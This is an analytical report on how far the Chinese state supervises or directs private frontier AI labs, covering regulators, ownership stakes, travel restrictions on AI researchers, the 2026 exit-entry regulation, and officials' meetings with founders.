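# Chinese state control over private frontier AI labs: is the state directing them or supervising them?

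## What is the difference between supervising an AI lab and directing it?

China's leading AI models come mostly from privately founded companies. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba, whose Qwen team builds its models. All five are frontier labs, meaning they train general-purpose AI models at or near the best available capability. The party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it leads) owns none of them outright, but it has a growing say in how they operate.

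It is hard to pin down how much say the state has in private labs. Leading AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official permission to travel abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting that InternetUA relayed in *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). A state-backed fund also has voting rights in DeepSeek that the other outside investors in the same funding round lack, according to a report in The Information that 金融界 relayed in *中国AI行业最大单轮融资* (2026). But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the company cared only about work that makes its models more intelligent, according to a source cited in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). His statement suggests that DeepSeek is not relying on Beijing for its research plan.

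Cheng and Lim (2025) argue in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* that scholars often oversimplify Chinese AI by describing it as a top-down, state-driven project that leaves others little choice. The word "control" is part of the problem because it covers both a fine for late paperwork and an order to build a particular model.

### The labs

DeepSeek and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, are both based in Hangzhou. Until 2026 all of DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder, Liang, also started (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). The Qwen team is a unit of Alibaba, so its budget depends on Alibaba's managers rather than on investors of its own.

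Yang Zhilin co-founded Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, in 2023. Zhipu, also in Beijing and known abroad as Z.ai, grew out of a Tsinghua University research group in 2019. Yan Junjie, a former executive at the computer-vision company SenseTime, started MiniMax in Shanghai in 2021. ByteDance, TikTok's Beijing parent, belongs in this group because of its Doubao models, and officials have called it into some of the same meetings.

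These labs are large businesses. In mid-June 2026, according to Jiang, Zhipu had a market value of about US$95 billion, while DeepSeek was valued at about $59 billion, Moonshot at $30 billion and MiniMax at just under $18 billion.

### The bodies that can act on them

Most binding rules on AI come from ministries and agencies, but the Party holds political power over these bodies. Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes how agencies report to Party commissions and how Party committees sit inside state bodies. The Party centre, meaning Xi Jinping and the senior leaders around him, gives political direction and approval and usually leaves the detailed requirements to others. The State Council, China's cabinet, can issue regulations that bind the whole country. For example, Premier Li Qiang signed a regulation governing exit from and entry into China in July 2026,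 as Xinhua reported in *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). The State Council also issues major development plans, such as the 2025 "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the most direct control over what a lab offers the public. Its powers come from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which it issued with six other bodies and which is available in English through AGORA. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. Inspectors can demand an explanation of training data and algorithms, and if a provider refuses to correct a breach, the authorities can suspend the service. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the CAC the clear leader among the regulators,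 but thought its position might weaken once the rules moved beyond online content. That has not obviously happened. According to Sheehan, the CAC and its subordinate bodies have since taken up AI-enabled cyberattacks, the risks of AI agents and even loss of human control. The CAC is also the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff.

Two other bodies are mainly responsible for overseeing money and technology that cross the border. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, reviews foreign investment. In April 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. The NDRC apparently also coordinates AI policy across the government, though Sheehan notes that this role is not public and that he cannot confirm how it works. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs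 export controls. It works with the science ministry to draw up the catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) deals with industrial uses of AI and technical standards, as the law firm CMS explains in *AI laws and regulation in China*, and it also writes plans. *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out how the ministry and its partners want industries from aerospace to drug-making to use large models. Provincial and city governments handle much of the everyday contact with labs. A lab submits its CAC filing to the provincial internet office first, and it applies to the provincial commerce department for a licence to export restricted technology. Local governments also run investment funds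 and subsidise computing, so they can offer labs support as well as refuse them approval.

None of these powers lets officials assign a lab its next project. That is only weak evidence that the state doesn't direct labs, because Chinese officials also use guidance. Guidance consists of instructions that officials give orally or informally, without a published rule, and expect firms to follow. It can carry mild or severe demands, so whether it counts as supervision or direction depends on what officials demand.

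### Three levels and five domains

For most purposes, state control over a lab can be divided into three levels. Under *supervision*, the state sets rules, demands reports and punishes breaches, while the lab chooses its own work. With *approval power*, the state must agree, case by case, before a lab or its staff may do something. Under *direction*, the state chooses what a lab researches, trains or builds with, or picks the people who make those choices. This scale is a tool for sorting measures, and Chinese law does not use it.

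Suppose that Lantern, an invented start-up in Chengdu, runs a public chatbot. The state is supervising Lantern when it requires all such companies to report serious faults within a day and the regulator fines Lantern for reporting one a week late. It has approval power when Lantern's chief scientist must ask an office for permission to give a talk in Singapore and the office is free to refuse. It is directing Lantern when officials tell the company to drop its video model and use the chips for a system that runs factories. It would also be directing Lantern if officials said nothing about factories but replaced the chief scientist with someone who would make the switch.

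Each level can turn up in any of five domains. The entries here are hypothetical.

| Domain | Supervision | Approval power | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The lab reports its staff's foreign trips afterwards | An engineer needs permission before each trip | Officials pick the chief scientist |
| Money | The lab discloses its shareholders | An agency must clear each foreign investor | Officials decide how the lab spends its capital |
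| Public products | The lab pays a fine if its chatbot produces banned content | A chatbot cannot launch until a regulator agrees | Officials order a particular product |
| Transfers abroad | A published list bans some exports for everyone | The lab needs a licence for each transfer | Officials choose which foreign customers the lab serves |
| Research agenda and computing | The lab runs an ethics committee and keeps records | An agency must agree to each very large training run | Officials choose the next model, or the chips for training it |

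Some domains matter more than others. A state could hold approval power over the first four but leave the fifth alone, and the lab would still be free in its core work. Computing belongs with the research agenda because the number and type of chips a lab can use largely determine which models it can train.

The official name of a control is a poor guide to its level. MERICS, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the CAC's review of public chatbots as a licence in all but name, although the term "filing" suggests supervision. If a lab cannot launch until the regulator accepts its filing, the regulator has approval power. One document can also contain two levels of control. The revised export catalogue that MOFCOM and the science ministry put out in draft in October 2026 would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list, as Global Times reported in *China adds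 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A lab can plan around a prohibition because it is a fixed rule, but it must ask for permission each time it wants to export a restricted technology.

### How far a veto reaches

Even extensive power to approve or block projects usually does not amount to direction. Suppose Lantern has four possible projects for next year, which it ranks in this order: an open model for foreign developers, a coding agent, a medical model, and the factory system. Officials want the factory system. If they have only a veto and use it on the open model, Lantern moves on to the coding agent. They would have to veto all three higher-ranked projects to get the one they want, and even then Lantern might prefer to do nothing and keep its money. Officials can use a veto to push a lab down its own list of projects, but not to add a project to that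 list.

Approval power can still influence what a lab works on, though. A founder who expects officials to refuse the open model may never propose it, so the veto changes the lab's work without leaving a refusal for anyone to find. Officials may also use an approval in one area to get something in another. The office that grants the Singapore trip could let Lantern know that permission would come more easily if the factory system made progress. Officials would then be using approval power to direct the lab, and this possibility makes a long list of approvals worrying even when each one is narrow.

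Whether the state is directing a lab depends on who first proposed the work and whether the lab could have refused it and carried on much as before. Counting approvals will not answer that question. By this test, a subsidy of any size is not direction if the lab can decline it, but it is if the state threatens to punish a refusal.

### Before 2025

The party-state's earlier campaign against private technology companies consisted mostly of very harsh supervision, together with approval power over listings. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 for abusing its dominant position. That July the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after Didi had listed in New York, and a year later it fined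 the company about 8 billion yuan. The CAC also fined Didi's chief executive and its president personally, but both kept their jobs. The campaign did shift power, as Jack Ma largely withdrew from public life and later gave up control of Ant. The state came closest to direction when the central bank demanded that Ant overhaul its lending and return to its origins in payments. But it generally left management in place and did not take over decisions about what these companies would develop next.

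According to Sheehan, after ChatGPT came out, the gap with the United States alarmed China's leaders and led them to reconsider the balance between controlling technology companies and encouraging them. The 2023 rules on generative AI are consistent with that shift. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutions that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China, which left most of the fifth domain outside the main AI regulation.

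The exemption has since narrowed. MIIT-led rules, finalised on a trial basis in April 2026, apply to the developers themselves. The draft, which Georgetown's CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, would require organisations that create AI models to set up ethics committees or hire outside ones. The committees must confirm that the technology does not endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order. This is supervision of research as long as the committees answer to the lab, but it would become stronger than supervision if officials started to decide which projects pass.

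### What each kind of evidence can prove

Published rules are the best evidence available. Anyone can check their wording, and a rule in force shows that a power exists and what penalties a breach may bring. It does not show that anyone has used the power. For example, the exit and entry regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 lets the authorities stop a citizen from leaving China for breaking technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security, according to ABC News's *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The wording does not show whether they have stopped any AI researcher on that ground.

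Draft rules deserve less weight than final ones because ministries change them. The draft of the 2023 measures would have required every provider of public generative AI services to apply for a security assessment. The final version limited this requirement to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people (Library of Congress, 2023). The October 2026 export catalogue may change in the same way.

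Company registry records are official and precise about who owns what. After a change on 17 November 2026, the National AI Fund, a state-backed investment fund, held 0.3925 percent of DeepSeek and Liang held 25.6041 percent directly, according to 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's stake at about 67 percent, an estimate that includes his indirect holdings. The registry record does not give the size of the funding round, as Yicai Global noted in *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. It also cannot rule out a private agreement about votes or board seats, so a tiny state stake is weak evidence that the state has little influence.

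Statements on the record rank third. They commit a named body to a position, but the speaker usually has an interest in the matter. When the exit regulation took effect, the National Immigration Administration assured Global Times, a Party newspaper, that the regulation would not restrict normal activities (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities*, 2026). Even taken at face value, this assurance covers only one regulation and does not rule out a separate practice of asking AI staff to clear their trips in advance.

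Press reports from unnamed sources come last, but unfortunately they matter most for the question of direction. An official who wanted to steer a lab's research would probably give guidance in a meeting, and the only public trace might be what someone present later told a reporter. Such reports can show that well-placed people describe a practice, but they seldom show how widespread it is, or whether an official gave an order or only suggested an idea. Ten websites repeating one Bloomberg story count as one report.

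Claims from unnamed sources can sometimes be checked. In July 2026 Reuters cited three unnamed people who said MOFCOM had led talks with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models (published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). Three months later MOFCOM published its draft catalogue, with 23 additions related to AI, so the sources were right that controls were coming. But *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft left out access through application programming interfaces, which let customers use a model that stays on the lab's own servers. Only one of the three sources in the July story said officials had discussed making leaks of AI technology an offence under national security law.

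## Who restricts the foreign travel of AI researchers, and how far do the limits reach?

Early in 2025, Chinese officials were advising AI founders not to visit the United States. By May 2026, government agencies required some staff at private labs to ask permission before travelling abroad, and by that September the spouses and children of some executives had to ask as well. The government has not published this requirement. Almost all the evidence comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, The Information or Bloomberg, and later articles have often misreported their accounts.

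### Advice in early 2025

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February 2025 that Chinese officials were telling executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip was absolutely necessary, according to a Reuters summary, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). Those who went anyway had to tell the authorities before leaving and, once home, brief them on what they had done and whom they had met. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that officials gave the instructions in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. There was no official ban, as Nover (2025) also noted in GZERO Media's AI newsletter.

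According to the Journal, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng turned down an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, and the founder of another major start-up called off a visit to the United States in 2024. Liang's absence is weak evidence of a travel restriction. The Asia Business Daily presents it as a result of the official advice, but Timsina's summary gives no reason for it, and busy founders often skip conferences. The other founder reportedly cancelled on instructions from Beijing, so the "advice" amounted to a ban on the trip. That cancellation came before DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI in January 2025, so officials were not simply reacting to DeepSeek's fame.

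For most people, though, the travel limits were guidance with some supervision. Officials wanted to know about trips and pressured people not to take them, but an executive who insisted could apparently still go.

### Who took DeepSeek's passports?

About two weeks later, Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu of The Information reported that "company executives" had forbidden some DeepSeek employees in model research and development from traveling abroad freely, according to three people familiar with the company. Two other people told the reporters that Zhejiang's government had begun screening potential investors.

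High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, enforced the limits by keeping key employees' passports so that they could not leave the country without approval, according to NDTV, which cited the same report. This is slightly less than a ban, since someone could presumably approve a trip.

Many outlets then blamed the government. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* opens by saying that the Chinese government had confiscated the passports, then says a few lines later that High-Flyer had done so. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* names the authorities in its headline and describes High-Flyer as forced to act. Both articles summarized The Information's reporting, and neither offered evidence of its own that the state had given the order.

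Some later articles also give the wrong year for the first controls at DeepSeek. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in May 2026, dates them to "earlier this year" and puts the first reported case in March, shortly after R1's release. But R1 came out in January 2025, and Firstpost covered the passport story on 17 March 2025. The error makes more than a year of gradual tightening look like about two months, and makes a company's treatment of its own staff look like the start of a government campaign.

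The state may still have been involved. Officials in Zhejiang were discouraging foreign travel at about the same time, and according to NDTV's summary, the government was tightening its rules on DeepSeek to stop leaks and keep key employees from leaving. ForkLog reports that the stated reason for holding the passports was that staff might know commercial or even state secrets. Only the state can decide what counts as a state secret, so if DeepSeek's executives used that term, they were probably thinking about what officials would want, whether or not an official had asked.

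DeepSeek also had its own reasons to limit travel, since after R1 every rival would have liked to hire its engineers or learn how they worked. The executives may have followed an instruction, expected one, or just wanted to keep their staff. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* treated the source of the order as unconfirmed, and it remains so. The number of people who handed in passports is also unknown, but The Decoder put DeepSeek's entire workforce at about 130, so it was small compared with the number affected by later restrictions.

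### Permission from the state

Unlike earlier reporting, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (26 May 2026) identifies government agencies as the decision-makers. It reports that they had begun requiring permission for foreign trips by people in advanced AI work at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private firms whom they considered strategically important. If that is accurate, the state had moved from giving guidance on travel to requiring its approval.

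The Next Web described the same Bloomberg report as a story about researchers surrendering their passports to their employers, and said the line between company policy and government guidance is blurred in practice. That line matters a good deal to the question of who controls the labs, though it may well be blurred for an engineer who wants to go to a conference. A lab that keeps its engineers' passports can hand them back when it likes, but if a government agency has to approve a trip, the lab may be unable to send an engineer even if its managers want her to go.

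Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*. But The Wall Street Journal, The Information and Bloomberg each had their own sources, and all describe pressure on the same kind of people. It is reasonable to believe that some leading staff at private labs now need permission from the state, but it is much harder to say how many do or which agency they have to ask.

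Officials seem to choose people individually, based on how important they think each person's work is. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, reported in Fortune's technology newsletter that the restrictions cover founders, researchers and executives, but it was unclear whether seniority or role decided who was on the list. Neither a high rank nor a job at Alibaba seems to be enough to put someone on it. A mid-level engineer who knows how to keep a large training run stable could in principle matter more to officials than a vice-president in charge of sales. The Next Web wrote of several thousand researchers as the controls spread, but gave no source for that number.

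### Spouses and children

The Taiwanese outlet Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026) cites a further Bloomberg report, dated 28 September 2026, that agencies had recently started explaining wider restrictions to founders of well-known start-ups and heads of strategically important companies. Some AI and chip executives learned that their spouses and children would need government approval even for a short trip. This was not a blanket ban on travel, and it was unclear whether the same rule applied to the family of every restricted person. According to InternetUA, two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for family trips, and the authorities planned to add more names to the list over time.

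Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控* (2026) cites an executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company, who said that he and other staff with access to secrets had faced exit restrictions for several years. Even a trip to Hong Kong needed strict vetting. His wife and children, however, could still travel, and his children could apply to study abroad as usual. This is one person's account, and he works on chips rather than models, but it suggests that the family rule was far from universal in September 2026, and that parts of the AI industry had travel vetting well before Bloomberg described it at the labs.

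### An old practice in a new place

China has for years limited the travel of people in sensitive jobs, including key university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies, and in some cases their families, according to Newtalk's *愈管愈寬！* (2026). In 2026, officials extended the practice to private companies. iNews24's *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화* (2026), a South Korean summary of the Bloomberg story, describes the state as starting to manage private-sector talent like a national-security asset.

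The older system depends heavily on the employer. Public bodies approve their officials' private trips and often keep their travel documents, according to an August 2026 analysis of the rules by Song and Guan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. An official who travels without approval has usually committed an internal disciplinary offence, but border officers will stop the official only if a competent authority has formally imposed an exit restriction and told the immigration service.

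Needing an employer's permission to travel is nearly the same as needing the state's permission when the state owns the employer, but not at a private lab. High-Flyer restricted DeepSeek's engineers roughly as a ministry restricts its staff, which may be why so many journalists assumed that the government had taken their passports. The rules for public officials don't obviously apply to the labs either. According to Song and Guan, the category covers civil servants, managers of state-owned enterprises and others who perform public duties. Whether someone counts depends on the functions they actually perform, and an engineer who writes training code for DeepSeek performs no public function in any ordinary sense. Officials who wanted a say over these engineers' travel would have needed some other means.

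### What the 2026 exit and entry regulation allows

The State Council's exit and entry regulation took effect that September. Its text does not support the claim in Newtalk's October article that it supplied the legal basis for the later tightening, at least for routine permission.

News reports use "travel ban" for measures that work quite differently:

| | Employer keeps the passport | State pre-approval | Exit ban |
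|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company | A government agency | A named authority, which instructs border officers |
| Whom it covers | Staff the company selects | People on an unpublished list, and some relatives | One named person |
| What sets it off | A sensitive job | Work that officials consider important | A breach of the rules or a threat to national security |
| Reported case | DeepSeek, March 2025 | Alibaba and DeepSeek, May 2026 | The founders of Manus, 2026 |

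Article 4 of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) sets out an export-control ground for exit bans. It applies to a citizen who "violates export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" and by doing so "may endanger national industrial security or technological security", in the translation published by the China newsletter Sinocism. The commerce ministry or another competent department of the State Council makes the decision.

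That wording requires a violation. Song and Guan conclude that the authorities may not stop people from leaving merely because of their occupation or employer. In the Chinese version of their analysis, *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), they state explicitly that the regulation adds no general requirement to seek approval before leaving. Other lawyers also read the regulation as extending the list of reasons for a ban. In *出境入境管理的新变化与实务提示* (2026), their Han Kun colleagues Chen, Duan and Xie treat the new grounds as additions to those in Article 12 of the main exit and entry law. Zhou makes the same point for the law firm DLA Piper in *China's new exit and entry regulation* (2026).

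The regulation also came too late to explain the pre-approval requirement that Bloomberg described in May. The State Council published it two months after that report, and it took effect nearly four months after the report. And Article 4 cannot explain why a spouse who has broken no export rule needs permission to spend a week in Thailand.

The ground for a ban is still broad. The phrase "other regulations" leaves the list of possible offences open, and the damage only has to be possible. Under the same article, people punished with detention for crossing the border illegally face a ban of six months to three years, but a ban on export-control grounds has no fixed term. An engineer can also break export rules fairly easily by accident. Song and Guan warn companies that a conversation, a cloud folder or remote access to a system could count as a transfer of controlled technology. An engineer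 might therefore export a restricted training method by explaining it over dinner in Singapore.

Article 3 could also affect AI staff when no export rule is involved. Immigration officers may ask travellers why they are going abroad, demand documents or electronic data to support the answer, and refuse exit to anyone who makes a false statement. Someone who claims to be going on holiday but is flying to a job interview in California now risks being refused exit.

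Article 6 of the regulation also gives people some protection by requiring the authority that imposes a ban to tell them in writing the facts and reasons for the decision and how to challenge it. But the authority need not do so where this could affect national security. Officials could easily invoke that exception against AI researchers, since national security is the usual reason for restricting their travel.

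CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, reads Article 4 more broadly than the Chinese lawyers do. Its《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》(2026) describes the article as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even if nobody has broken an export rule, and gives the ban on Manus's chief executive as an example. This reading stretches the new wording but is close to the truth about Chinese law as a whole. Article 12 of the main law, in force since July 2013, already lets State Council departments bar people who may endanger national security and interests from leaving, without requiring a violation. Officials used exit bans in the Manus case months before the new regulation existed. The regulation therefore gave them little new power over AI researchers. It served mostly as a warning to engineers that they can lose the right to leave over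 technology exports. Asia Times saw the same purpose, describing the rules as a way to stop experienced engineers from leaking know-how.

The pre-approval system may rest on China's law on guarding state secrets, which requires people whose posts involve state secrets to get approval before going abroad. The chip executive who spoke to Sing Tao used the standard term for such staff to describe himself and his colleagues. If officials have classified leading researchers at DeepSeek or Alibaba the same way, they have a legal basis for vetting every foreign trip, but no one has publicly confirmed this classification. The system may instead rest on guidance alone, which the labs follow because refusing would be foolish.

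The regulation may also lead labs to restrict their researchers' travel even if the government doesn't tell them to. Song and Guan advise technology companies to make foreign travel part of their export-control compliance. They recommend sorting employees by how sensitive their work is, keeping written records of trips, and settling in advance what each traveller may discuss. A cautious lab that follows this advice will end up vetting its best researchers' travel, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from a government order.

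### Leaks, arrests and departures

Officials have not publicly explained the travel limits on AI researchers, so the reported reasons also come from unnamed sources. The publicly stated reasons for the September regulation are much more general. The Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) cites further opening-up, "new challenges" and the safety of travellers.

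According to the Journal's sources, officials feared that experts abroad would give away confidential information about China's progress in AI, and that the United States might have an executive detained to use as a bargaining chip. One precedent was Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei executive whom Canada arrested in 2018 at Washington's request. The Decoder's summary adds that officials worried American companies might acquire valuable technology. Losing people was another concern. Noqta, a Tunisian technology site, claims that the authorities had warned headhunters not to poach DeepSeek's staff, but this is thin evidence without a stronger source.

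The risk of arrest explains only some of these measures. It is a good reason to avoid the United States and its close allies, as officials advised in early 2025. But it does little to justify requiring permission for travel to any destination, and it hardly explains why a chip executive needs vetting to visit Hong Kong.

Fear of leaks is a better explanation for that. DeepSeek publishes its model weights for anyone to download, but its engineers know a great deal that cannot be learned from the weights. A competitor would value knowing which experiments failed, for example, or what the lab plans to train next.

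Neither reason does much to explain the family rule. An executive's young children are unlikely to know anything about how models are trained. The rule makes most sense as a way to prevent emigration, because an executive whose family is still in China will almost certainly return from a conference. Newtalk's October article reports similar speculation that the stated reason would be the family's safety and the real one would be to prevent whole households from fleeing. According to InternetUA's account of the Bloomberg report, Meta's purchase of Manus had increased officials' fear of losing people and technology, although Newtalk's September article cautions that there is no evidence the deal directly caused the new restrictions. If this reading is right, the purpose of the controls has shifted since early 2025 from protecting travellers towards preventing emigration.

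### What the limits might cost

The main objection to the restrictions is that they may drive away the talent they are meant to keep. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in May 2026 that in retaining talent "carrots are more important than sticks", as Nusca reported. The limits fall on people whose work has become important, so an ambitious student can see that she may lose the freedom to travel if she succeeds at a Chinese lab. The easiest way to avoid that is to leave before anyone considers her important. Bloomberg similarly concluded, according to InternetUA, that Chinese specialists with global ambitions may have to choose between staying at home and leaving early in their careers.

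Travel limits also reduce collaboration. Papers and model weights can still cross the border, but much of what researchers learn from one another comes from working or talking together. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," a scholar named Li at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, said in an article excerpted in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). Li was describing the combined effect of visa restrictions, export controls and travel scrutiny, so China's rules are only part of the cause. Li also expected elite researchers and founders to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers found it harder, whereas China's list targets the elite.

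A study of 201 DeepSeek researchers, reported by The Decoder, gives some indication of how much the company relied on foreign experience before the limits tightened. It found that 49 had spent time in the United States. Only seven of the 49 stayed there long-term, and around 40 percent went from China to the United States and back. The 49 were highly cited, with an average of 2,200 citations each. At the time of the analysis, just 15 of the 201 worked at American institutions.

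About three-quarters of the researchers had no recorded American experience, so DeepSeek could probably keep building good models even if its staff seldom went abroad. That weakens the claim that travel limits will cripple Chinese labs. But the returnees were accomplished and could choose where to work, and moving back to China looks less attractive if they would need an agency's permission to leave again. The main effect of the limits could therefore be to keep researchers who are already abroad from returning.

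Nobody has yet shown that this is happening. The Next Web mentions an 89 percent fall since 2017 in the migration of AI talent to the United States, but that figure is not specific to people from China, and most of the period came before the Chinese restrictions. American visa policy would also lower the figure. In early December 2026, the September rules had been in force for less than three months, too soon to expect good evidence of their effect on careers.

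### What control over travel lets the state decide

Pre-approval lets officials decide whether a researcher speaks at a conference, meets a foreign partner or interviews for a job overseas. Officials can also make it very hard for a lab's leaders to move the company out of China. But these powers don't determine which model the lab builds next. A DeepSeek engineer who cannot fly to San Francisco can still train the model that Liang wants on whatever chips the company has. None of the reports describes an official making a trip conditional on a change in research.

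The limits could still influence research indirectly. Founders who can leave have some protection against unwelcome demands, because officials know that pushing too hard may drive the company out of China. That protection mostly disappears once the founders and their families need permission to travel. A founder will then find it harder to refuse when an official suggests that the lab work on something else, even if the official makes no threat about travel.

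Travel limits may also push researchers away from the work officials consider most important. If officials restrict the people doing that work, a researcher who values her freedom has a reason to choose a subject they consider unimportant. She might work on video games instead of frontier language models.

To choose people for the list by the importance of their work, officials have to know who does what inside each lab, or ask someone who does. They would learn more from reports before and after each trip, including whom the researchers know abroad. The state would need this kind of information to direct the labs' research, so collecting it for travel permits would make direction easier to attempt, though it does not amount to direction.

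## What do Chinese officials ask for when they meet AI founders?

At publicized meetings, China's leaders have asked AI founders to give policy advice, create jobs and help spread AI through industry. Nothing published shows them asking for a particular model. Officials appear to be more specific in private. The private talks reporters have described in most detail took place in June and July 2026 and were about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models.

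Officials meet founders in three settings. At a symposium, a senior leader gathers prominent people, listens to short speeches and gives one of his own, and state media publish a summary called a readout. At a consultation, a ministry discusses rules it is considering with the firms that would have to follow them. In a summons, a regulator calls in a company it suspects of a breach and demands a correction. Regulators summoned Jack Ma and other Ant executives the day before they halted Ant's listing in 2020, and the CAC has more recently summoned seven AI labs.

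Outsiders can learn from a symposium who is in favour, but very little about what the guests said. A summons can be more informative, because regulators often announce the alleged fault, which reveals what they want stopped. Consultations, where a firm has the best chance of changing an official's mind, usually stay private until a draft rule appears or someone talks to a reporter.

### The premier's guests

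At a symposium on 20 January 2025, Premier Li Qiang asked Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and the other guests to work hard in their own fields, report on social conditions and public opinion, and propose more policies, according to Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025). Liang's remarks are not in the readout. The meeting was about the draft of the government's annual work report, and the eight other guests included a banker, a robotics executive, a specialist in ancient books and an Olympic gymnast (ChinaTalk, *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism*). DeepSeek released R1 the same day, so officials must have invited Liang before that model made him famous.

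Yan Junjie of MiniMax spoke at the next January's symposium, ten days after his company listed in Hong Kong. Zhang's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* calls him the second person from an AI company to attend, after Liang. But Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, which also builds large models, went in January 2024, so the claim is true only if Baidu doesn't count as an AI company. The guests discussed the draft five-year plan for 2026–2030 as well as the work report, so Yan could comment on policy for his own industry. Li Qiang asked the guests to show "a stronger sense of responsibility" and describe economic conditions as they really were, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China’s Premier*.

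Li met Moonshot's Yang Zhilin in April 2026. At that meeting he pressed for faster use of AI in manufacturing under the "AI+" plan, according to Flanders-China's *Premier Li Qiang urges faster adoption of industrial AI*. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs meeting on economic situation* (2026), which names no guests, reports that he also hoped entrepreneurs would do more for innovation, employment and incomes. *Li Qiang invites Moonshot AI to econ symposium* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, says that senior leaders had by then met nearly every major Chinese model developer.

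No AI founder spoke at the July symposium, unlike at the preceding ones. The four company heads who spoke came from the oil group Sinopec, the retailer Pangdonglai, Shandong Heavy Industry and the computer maker Sugon, according to 凤凰网's *重要节点，总理主持召开经济形势专家和企业家座谈会，8人现场发言* (2026). Li still called for large-scale commercial use of AI, according to Xinhua's *China's premier chairs symposium on economic situation involving experts, entrepreneurs* (2026).

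Most of these requests are so vague that a lab could meet them without changing what it does. The exception is the push for AI in manufacturing, which is the closest the premier came in public to telling AI companies what to work on. But he was setting out policy for the whole economy, and the April guests also included the chairman of a port operator. The readouts include no task for Moonshot and no penalty for a lab that does not work on manufacturing.

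### Xi's meeting with private entrepreneurs

Xi Jinping met dozens of private entrepreneurs in Beijing on 17 February 2025. Six of them spoke: the heads of Huawei, the carmaker BYD, the animal-feed company New Hope, Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sat in the front row but did not speak, according to Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*. The main state outlets named only some of the guests. The public learned that Liang was there from video footage and from a state broadcaster's social media account, which The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi* cites.

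State media did not report what the six speakers proposed, as Wenxuecity (2025), a Chinese-language site, pointed out. With so little to go on, commentators studied the pictures and drew up seating charts, as *Not just Alibaba's Jack Ma* (Gordon, 2025) describes. This was a reasonable way to judge who was back in favour, and Jack Ma's presence was news in itself, but the pictures could not show what anyone had agreed to do.

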